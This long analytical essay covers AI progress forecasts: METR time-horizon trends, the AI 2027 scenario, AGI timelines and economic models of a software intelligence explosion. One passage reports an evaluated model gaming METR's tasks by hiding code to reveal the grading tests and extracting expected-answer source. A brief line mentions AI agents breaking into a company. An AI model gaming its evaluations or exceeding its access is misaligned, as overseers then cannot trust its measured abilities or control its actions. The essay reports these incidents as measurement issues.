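The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on where the trend starts. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled about every 200 days since 2019 (196 in one version, 207 in another), every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates produce quite different forecasts when projected from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026.

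| Data used | Doubling time | Time until a working month (167 hours) | Time until a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 200 days | 22 months | Nearly 4 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the tasks had changed.

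By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Even in the enlarged suite, only 5 of 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Finding the limit of a model's ability requires tasks that the model fails, and without enough of them, METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take 11 months. David Rein of METR warned that the staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

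METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

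Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Dropping them gave about 71 hours, according to *METR*, a page about the model by the software company Tabbit. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than a year of progress on the fast trend. Counting the cheats as failures may understate the horizon, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes rewards a skill that METR was not trying to measure.

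METR began to rely less on the chart. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the analysis with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth has continued on tasks with checkable answers.

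The results were much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas those from a year earlier were clearly below it.

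### Whether the trend describes real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score each one automatically, nobody else is involved, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. The sampling problem casts doubt on any particular number of hours, but less on the growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve each horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged. The difference between tidy and messy tasks is a more serious problem, because models could be improving faster on one than the other.

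The technology writer Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models complete real tasks with 80% success when the tasks would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 at Google. He uses data that the two companies published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's trend would give nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate.

Part of that gap arises because METR timed skilled programmers who were usually new to the task. METR thought someone who knew the code might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, messiness and extrapolation errors account for only the remaining factor of about three. Naam's other finding is harder to explain. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. If the gap stays at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work will be about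 18 months behind the benchmark at the current rate. If the gap is widening, we cannot use the chart to predict when AI will do real research. Four months is a short record, though, and staff may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and a takeoff follows within a year. The authors considered this one plausible path, and some of them expected a slower one.

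The scenario's forecast soon seemed to be failing. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of that year, and couldn't see how any model would get there in time. No model did, but by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

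AI 2027 predicted a superhuman programmer 23 months after its publication. When its authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

The result for 2026 depends on the measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this puts the world several months ahead of the scenario, but Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks by more than a hundred times. Both could be right if AI speeds up research by doing a huge number of short tasks well.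 The scenario would then have been roughly right about the pace of research but wrong about how AI would achieve it.

### Why one group gives 2028 and another 2050

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company | About 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | About 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
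| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The dates come from spring 2026. They are about twenty years apart, but they are answers to different questions. A system could do all the coding at Anthropic and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager. The Institute's question also requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it is first built.

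The Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so they gave AGI roughly that chance of arriving by 2050, and their unconditional median is later than 2050.

How much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions depends on how long one expects it to take to get from automated coding to AGI. AI Futures expects AI to surpass top experts at nearly all mental work within a few years of the automated coder, because it thinks automated coding will speed up the rest of AI research. On that theory, the difference in definitions explains only a few of the twenty years. A panel member might instead expect automated coding by 2032 but think that other professions will take another two decades, because they depend on private knowledge, trust and judgement. In that case, the difference in definitions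 explains nearly all of the gap. Forecasters who agree about coding could therefore still differ by twenty years about AGI, because they disagree about how fast the takeoff will be.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Views on this question also vary with where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. They included seven researchers from leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine from universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

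Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to people inside the companies having watched a series of confident objections fail. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so the agreement among their researchers is partly a result of recruitment.

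The count of twenty is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on self-improving models or personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme, so people who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be invited. One author devised the interview categories alone, and the team used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort participants' positions for the main charts. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many people hold each view.

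One participant suggested that if METR's trend was real, one could predict when models would reach a 40-hour time horizon, perhaps five doublings away. Roughly 15 months later, METR's November update put the best models' horizon at about a working week. Five doublings in 15 months is one every three months, close to the fast trend. But the participants who used this milestone imagined AI completing 40-hour research projects by itself, and the models reached it on tasks with checkable answers.

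### The best case for a long distance

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack a model of the physical world, cannot plan properly, and accumulate errors. If each step of a task has a chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps.

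The formula is correct, but it limits the length of a task only if the error rate, *e*, stays fixed. If *e* falls to 0.1%, the model gets through 693 steps. METR's horizons have grown since 2019 as we would expect if error rates were falling steadily, or if models were getting better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. LeCun's separate argument about the physical world may well be right for robots, but it is less clear why a system would need knowledge of the physical world to write and test training code.

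Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, said in 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. At Tesla he had seen how much work it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product, and he thinks each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same effort. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues that the 50% success rate used in METR's chart is a low bar and that nobody has published the curve for 95% or 99%.

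LeCun's formula gives a rough idea of how long those nines might take. For a model to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of the same length, its error rate has to fall by a factor of about 69, or six halvings. That takes 22 months if error rates halve every 3.6 months, and about three and a half years if they halve every 7 months. The last nines could take longer, because the formula may be too optimistic. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. If the last nines do take longer, Karpathy's ten years is a reasonable estimate, and the data don't yet support a much longer one on grounds of reliability alone.

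The most confident sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, defining AGI as a system that learns from as few examples as a person, is equally reliable and has equally original ideas. In late 2025 they could point out that agents mostly failed at practical work and that language models had made no real scientific discovery. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that, a year later, AI had helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company. No current model learns as efficiently as a person, but an AI could automate much of AI research without meeting such a strict definition.

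A probability of 0.1%, like Ng's comparison with Mars, needs grounds for ruling out a path that takes only about six years, and a list of missing abilities doesn't provide them. Language models went from OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, to an Olympiad gold medal in seven years. Three years before that medal, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance, more than twenty times the sceptics' figure.

The best evidence for a long distance is models' weakness on judgement. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Developers can train a model on a million programming problems because a computer can check the answers in seconds, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take years. METR's November results and the gap Naam found in real work both fit this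 explanation. A sceptic who relies on it can predict that models will keep improving on tasks with quick, clear answers while their judgement improves much more slowly, and others can check this soon. The rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year counts somewhat against that prediction, but it comes from a handful of tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

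## Whether automated research would speed itself up, 2023 to 2026

Whether automated coding leads to superintelligence in one year or in twenty depends largely on the returns to research. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked people to express these returns as equations, but few did so for the next ten years. Since 2023 economists and forecasters have built models with numerical estimates. Most of the argument now depends on one ratio, which researchers can estimate roughly from the history of computer science.

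### A model built on compute

In June 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of takeoff that extended Cotra's work. He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He measured the gap between the two in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that AI able to do all of the work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it.

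Bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms all help close such a gap. If together they raise effective compute tenfold a year, closing it takes four years at that rate. But AI does a growing share of the work on chips and algorithms along the way, so the later part goes faster. Davidson estimated about a 50% chance of closing the gap in less than three years, and about a 25% chance of closing it in less than one.

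The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured. At the same pace of tenfold a year, closing a 100-fold gap takes two years and closing a millionfold gap takes six. Later models mostly avoid this problem by starting when AI already does all AI research. They also hold the number of chips fixed, which leaves chip factories out of the calculation.

### The software model

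Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for studying innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, scaled so that doubling A doubles the useful AI work the same chips do. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas run out. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

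Today E grows when companies hire people. Once AI does all the research, E grows with the software itself, because a program that needs half the computation lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β), so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller, every doubling takes longer. If they are equal, growth is exponential. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so fully automated research accelerates only if r is above 1.

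This is a testable form of the premise missing from Good's argument. In an example from Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), r is about 1.7 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, 1 if it takes twice as much, and about 0.63 if it takes three times as much.

Replacing E with A is safest when the improvement lets the same AI run on less compute. But better software can also make AI more capable, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, and admit that this is questionable. Their assumption could be too low, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

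### What the history of software suggests

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software quality eventually grows at r times that rate. So the simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour.

For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 4, though they warn against trusting it much. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and degrees awarded in one country are a questionable measure of the world's research.

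They put more weight on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The estimate for image recognition, which is the most relevant to modern AI, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Still, an r above 1 is not unusual. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware, although his figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, which makes it higher than an estimate for labour alone.

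Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which automated research would slow down.

Even these wide intervals leave out uncertainty about how to count researchers. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If software quality doubles every 12 months and the number of authors doubles every 17 months, r is about 1.4. But companies do a lot of AI research that they never publish. If the true amount of research was doubling every 10 months, r would be only 0.83. The count could also err in the other direction, by including people who publish in the field but contribute nothing to the measured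 improvement.

### The part that compute may have played

The historical estimates also come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. Some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, improves performance a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. A researcher who invented it with little compute available might have seen no reason to use it.

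Eth and Davidson also note that each increase in compute let researchers try algorithms at a new scale, where the first improvements are usually the easiest to find. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep looking for improvements at the same scales. If growing compute accounted for half of the measured growth in software, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7, and the prediction would change from acceleration to slowdown.

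Correcting for other omissions raises the estimate. Most of the data cover only the efficiency of initial training, not later improvements such as further training on particular skills or better tools for the model to use. These gains multiply together. Eth and Davidson guess that they could double r, and that gains in ability that efficiency measures miss could double it again. This raises their range to roughly 1 to 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware.

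The geometric midpoint of that last range is exactly 1. The adjustments are also guesses, and they are about as large as the differences between fields in the data. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion from software alone is "at least decently likely" and that nobody can be confident either way, which seems fair. The record is enough to refute the claim that diminishing returns must prevent an explosion, but not to show that they won't.

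These estimates of r also may not hold later, because r must fall as software approaches the best that fixed hardware can do, and it reaches zero at that limit. A value above 1 today points to an explosion only if r stays above 1 until AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson point out that earlier automation therefore makes an explosion more likely, because researchers will have used up less of the available improvement by then.

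### Two cases, and how little separates them

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes growth 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate at which better software has doubled the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

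4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

If λ is instead 0.90 and everything else stays the same, the difference between λ and β becomes −0.11, and each doubling takes about 8% longer than the one before. Nine doublings take about 56 months, and at the end software is improving half as fast as at the start. The r in this case, 0.89, lies inside two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals, so the case is not extreme.

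A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect them to get in each other's way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes the standard version of this equation, with λ at most 1. The ratio of λ to β is easier to estimate from historical data than either number alone, because the number of researchers and software both grew fairly steadily. The table therefore adds two cases with λ at 1, one that keeps the ratio from Chan and colleagues' example and one that keeps their β.

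| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Final pace, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | 11 times |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 21 months | 5.7 times |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% as long | 42 months | 0.94 times |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 108% as long | 56 months | 0.50 times |

The top two rows have the same r, but progress ends up twice as fast in one as in the other. The value of r determines whether research accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how strongly, so an estimate of r alone isn't enough to predict a date.

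Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good by this measure. At the starting pace they would have taken a little over 40 months, so the accelerating case fits about 3.4 years of software progress into 17 months. That is fast, but far from the near-vertical growth in the classic accounts. If the pattern continued, however, infinitely many further doublings would fit into less than two more months.

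The equation deserves the least trust during those two months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody has tested one on an economy or laboratory that doubles its output every two weeks.

### The jump that comes first

Both worked cases start with software improving at today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones makes no immediate difference. Eth and Davidson expect it to speed up progress considerably. They guess that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two before any further acceleration.

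If the first doubling takes one month, nine doublings take just under four months when λ is 1.40 and just over a year when λ is 0.90. So a developer below the threshold of 1 could still improve its software about 500-fold in about a year.

Eth and Davidson give their own example of progress that slows. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They compare this, very roughly, with the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Unlike today, the systems would already be able to do all AI research at the start of that year. With r at 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 12 weeks.

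If r is below 1, the process eventually slows down, but it could still be fast in the years when governments and companies would have to deal with it. People who argue only about whether r exceeds 1 can miss this.

The first jump could also be small. Recent models do better when they spend more computation on each problem, so the first AI able to do every research task might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, about as many as the leading companies already employ. More efficient software would increase the AI's output over the following months, and the takeoff would start much more like the gradual one Christiano described.

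### Months rather than days

Later in 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the size of an explosion as well as its speed in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The three main inputs to their model are the initial speed-up from automation (2 to 32 times), r (0.4 to 3.6), and how much software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). They drew values from these ranges many times and calculated the result for each draw.

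They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. "AI progress" here means progress from all sources at recent rates, including growth in compute, so three years of it is a larger gain than three years of software progress alone.

The limits on efficiency are the model's least reliable input. The researchers estimated them by asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the level of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In a reply to commenters, one of the two researchers agreed that the real uncertainty was far wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. There is some reason to think efficiency could rise a lot. Eth and Davidson argue that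 the first AI able to automate AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. If so, the brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that engineers can find out how to do it in a few months.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used a different method for the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*. They estimated how long human researchers would need for each step towards superintelligence with a fixed stock of chips. Then they divided each estimate by how much they thought AI would speed up the research.

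| Step | Years needed by people alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | About 5 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | About 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

The last column is based on the assumption that the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each unit of research completed. The steps add up to 118 years of human research in about ten months, close to the timing in the scenario.

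This layout shows what the forecast depends on. If every speed-up were half as large, the takeoff would last about 20 months. If AI never sped research up more than 25 times, it would last about five years, nearly four of them spent on the final step. The 95 years is also a guess about how long people would take to invent something that nobody understands yet. Kokotajlo and Lifland state the guess explicitly, so critics can substitute their own.

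Davidson and Houlden's central case and AI 2027 both involve a takeoff of about a year, and in Chan and colleagues' example, progress takes a year and a half to become ten times as fast. These are moderate takeoffs by Bostrom's durations. The models show timescales of days only at the end of a takeoff, or when r is in the upper part of its range.

A year may still be too short for institutions to respond. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and Davidson and Houlden expect three years of AI progress to fit into one. The numbers so far offer little support for Yudkowsky's idea of a takeoff over a weekend, but rather more for the weaker definition of a hard takeoff, one in which people can't respond while it is happening.

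### The time round the loop

In all the accelerating cases so far, modelled ability eventually reaches infinity, because in the equation every tiny gain immediately helps find the next one. Ord objects that each round of research takes time, so ability rises in steps.

With Chan and colleagues' numbers, the smooth curve reaches infinity after 19 months. If research instead runs in three-month rounds, and the AI researchers get better only at the end of each round, the software improves much more slowly. After 18 months it is about 18 times as good as at the start. It passes 512 times its starting level in the tenth round, which ends after 30 months, compared with 17 months on the smooth curve.

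Growth in this version is faster than any exponential but always finite. The first round improves the software by 41%, the sixth by 96% and the tenth by more than 400%. Ord argues that we should expect this kind of growth by default from a strong feedback loop. Earlier models made it look like a curiosity because their equation allows nothing between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

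Ord also works out that growth would be infinite exactly when the times taken by successive rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The halving series of 12, 6, 3 months and so on meets the condition on time. A series of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, where the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, fails it. Its first thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and although the rounds keep getting shorter, their total length grows without limit.

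Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord describes an AI that multiplies its ability each round by a factor that grows extremely fast, but never reaches infinity because its round times shrink like the second series. Another AI gains less each round than it did the round before, yet reaches infinity because its rounds shrink very slightly faster. Ord expects real systems to reach a minimum round length, but the comparison is still useful because companies can measure how long their rounds take. He suggests that governments might require developers to report this.

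It is still unclear how short training runs could become. Eth and Davidson think that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. In their example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the developer cuts the run to a third of its length and uses the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Four such rounds would cut a two-month run to about 18 hours. But they would require an 810,000-fold gain in training efficiency, which would take more than seven years at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. On this account, runs could become that short only after much of the explosion had already happened.

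Some loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, and a developer can train an existing model further without starting again. Ord doubts that the fastest loops would achieve much alone, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps redesigning its own tools will probably soon have tools about as good as it can use. At the slow end, a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design. The overall pace depends on how much improvement the loops that take weeks can provide, and nobody has published good data on that.

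Ord also notes that the equation assumes r stays the same as software improves, which is convenient but has no particular justification. Without that assumption, measurements over any limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because that depends on returns at levels no system has reached. An r above 1 in today's data is evidence that progress will accelerate in the near future, but weaker evidence about what happens later.

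This kind of growth also falls short of an explosion of intelligence. In most of these models, A measures how efficiently software uses chips, so the amount of AI labour explodes. Ord treats this as a lower bound in one respect, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he points out that even unlimited compute might not make current methods good at tasks where no computer can score the answer, so A could rise very steeply while performance on those tasks hardly improved.

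A rising growth rate is not enough to tell developers that an explosion is under way. Ord gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, the AI's ability would never become infinite, though many readers of the earlier models would take these figures as the start of a vertical line. After 12 months, its ability would still be about 310 times its starting level, compared with three times if growth had stayed at 10% a month.

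## What could hold an explosion back, 2025 to 2026

The equation behind these estimates includes only software and research labour. AI research also needs chips for experiments, data, months of training time and, so far, people to decide what is worth trying. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, therefore treats whether the loop starts and how quickly other constraints make it fizzle out as separate questions.

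A limit can prevent an explosion, delay it or cut it short. If a shortage of compute lowered r below 1, the acceleration would never begin. Ord's three-month research rounds would only delay it. If improvements stopped once software was 64 times as good, the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example would last about 15 months and produce progress that would have taken 27 months at the old pace.

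### Compute for experiments

An AI might think of a new training method in seconds, but testing it still requires training a model. With a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI researchers could run only roughly as many experiments as a few thousand people run today. Sceptics expect these AIs to spend most of their time waiting for results. Others reply that extra thinking reduces the number of experiments needed, because researchers can pick better ideas, design tests more carefully and try things at small scale first.

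Economists would describe this as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a buyer switches between two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of 2, a laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher, while at zero it keeps the same mix. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits research however many researchers there are.

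Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from what AI companies had bought. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, pay, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

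When Whitfill and Wu counted compute in raw operations, the elasticity came out at 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. It came out at −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value makes no sense in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the first estimate, a software intelligence explosion needs only an r above 1. On the second, it also needs new improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. They consider that implausible, since a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any AI researchers.

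Both results come from the fact that wages took a shrinking share of research spending. An operation on a chip became much cheaper relative to a researcher, so if companies spent a growing share of their money on these operations, they must have been readily substituting them for researchers. But the largest training runs also grew much larger. If each operation costs a tenth as much and a run uses 1,000 times as many, the run costs 100 times as much. Measured by the cost of a run, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as people do with things they can't replace.

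Both estimates are open to doubt. Adding the size of the largest training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw operations were the right measure. Whitfill and Wu write that their robustness checks left the results qualitatively the same, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89.

The second estimate has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu helped to write,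 cites a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of its research and development compute going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and a wrong ratio wouldn't bias the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

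Even if compute and labour are complements, an elasticity only slightly below 1 would allow a great deal of acceleration before compute stopped it. Suppose the two start out equally important and the number of researchers then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. In the formula Whitfill and Wu use, research effort can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, but it can rise 16-fold at 0.8 and 512-fold at 0.9. AI researchers might also become better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which would give them more useful experiments from the same chips. The second estimate leaves out this possibility because it holds that skill constant.

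### Methods that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if they give the same answers. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the innovations responsible. They removed innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for others, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100-fold.

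Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly undemanding level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating from these results, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and, on a slightly different comparison, 352 times at 2023 budgets. The advantage grew each year partly because developers kept buying more compute.

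Altogether they could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 budgets. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in larger training runs.

A developer who had stayed at small scale would have got fewer than 7 doublings of efficiency from this research, instead of more than 14. Correcting for that would lower an r of 1.4 to roughly 0.7. Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate also becomes more believable, because finding methods whose gains depend on scale takes large experiments.

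But the proposed explosion would start at large scale. If the stock of chips stopped growing today, the leading companies could still do training runs far larger than those of 2023, and they could see the advantage of a new design that worked well at that size. They would lose the extra gains that existing methods deliver as runs grow, and they would miss any method that helps only at a scale they can't reach. The result is a good reason to lower estimates of r, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

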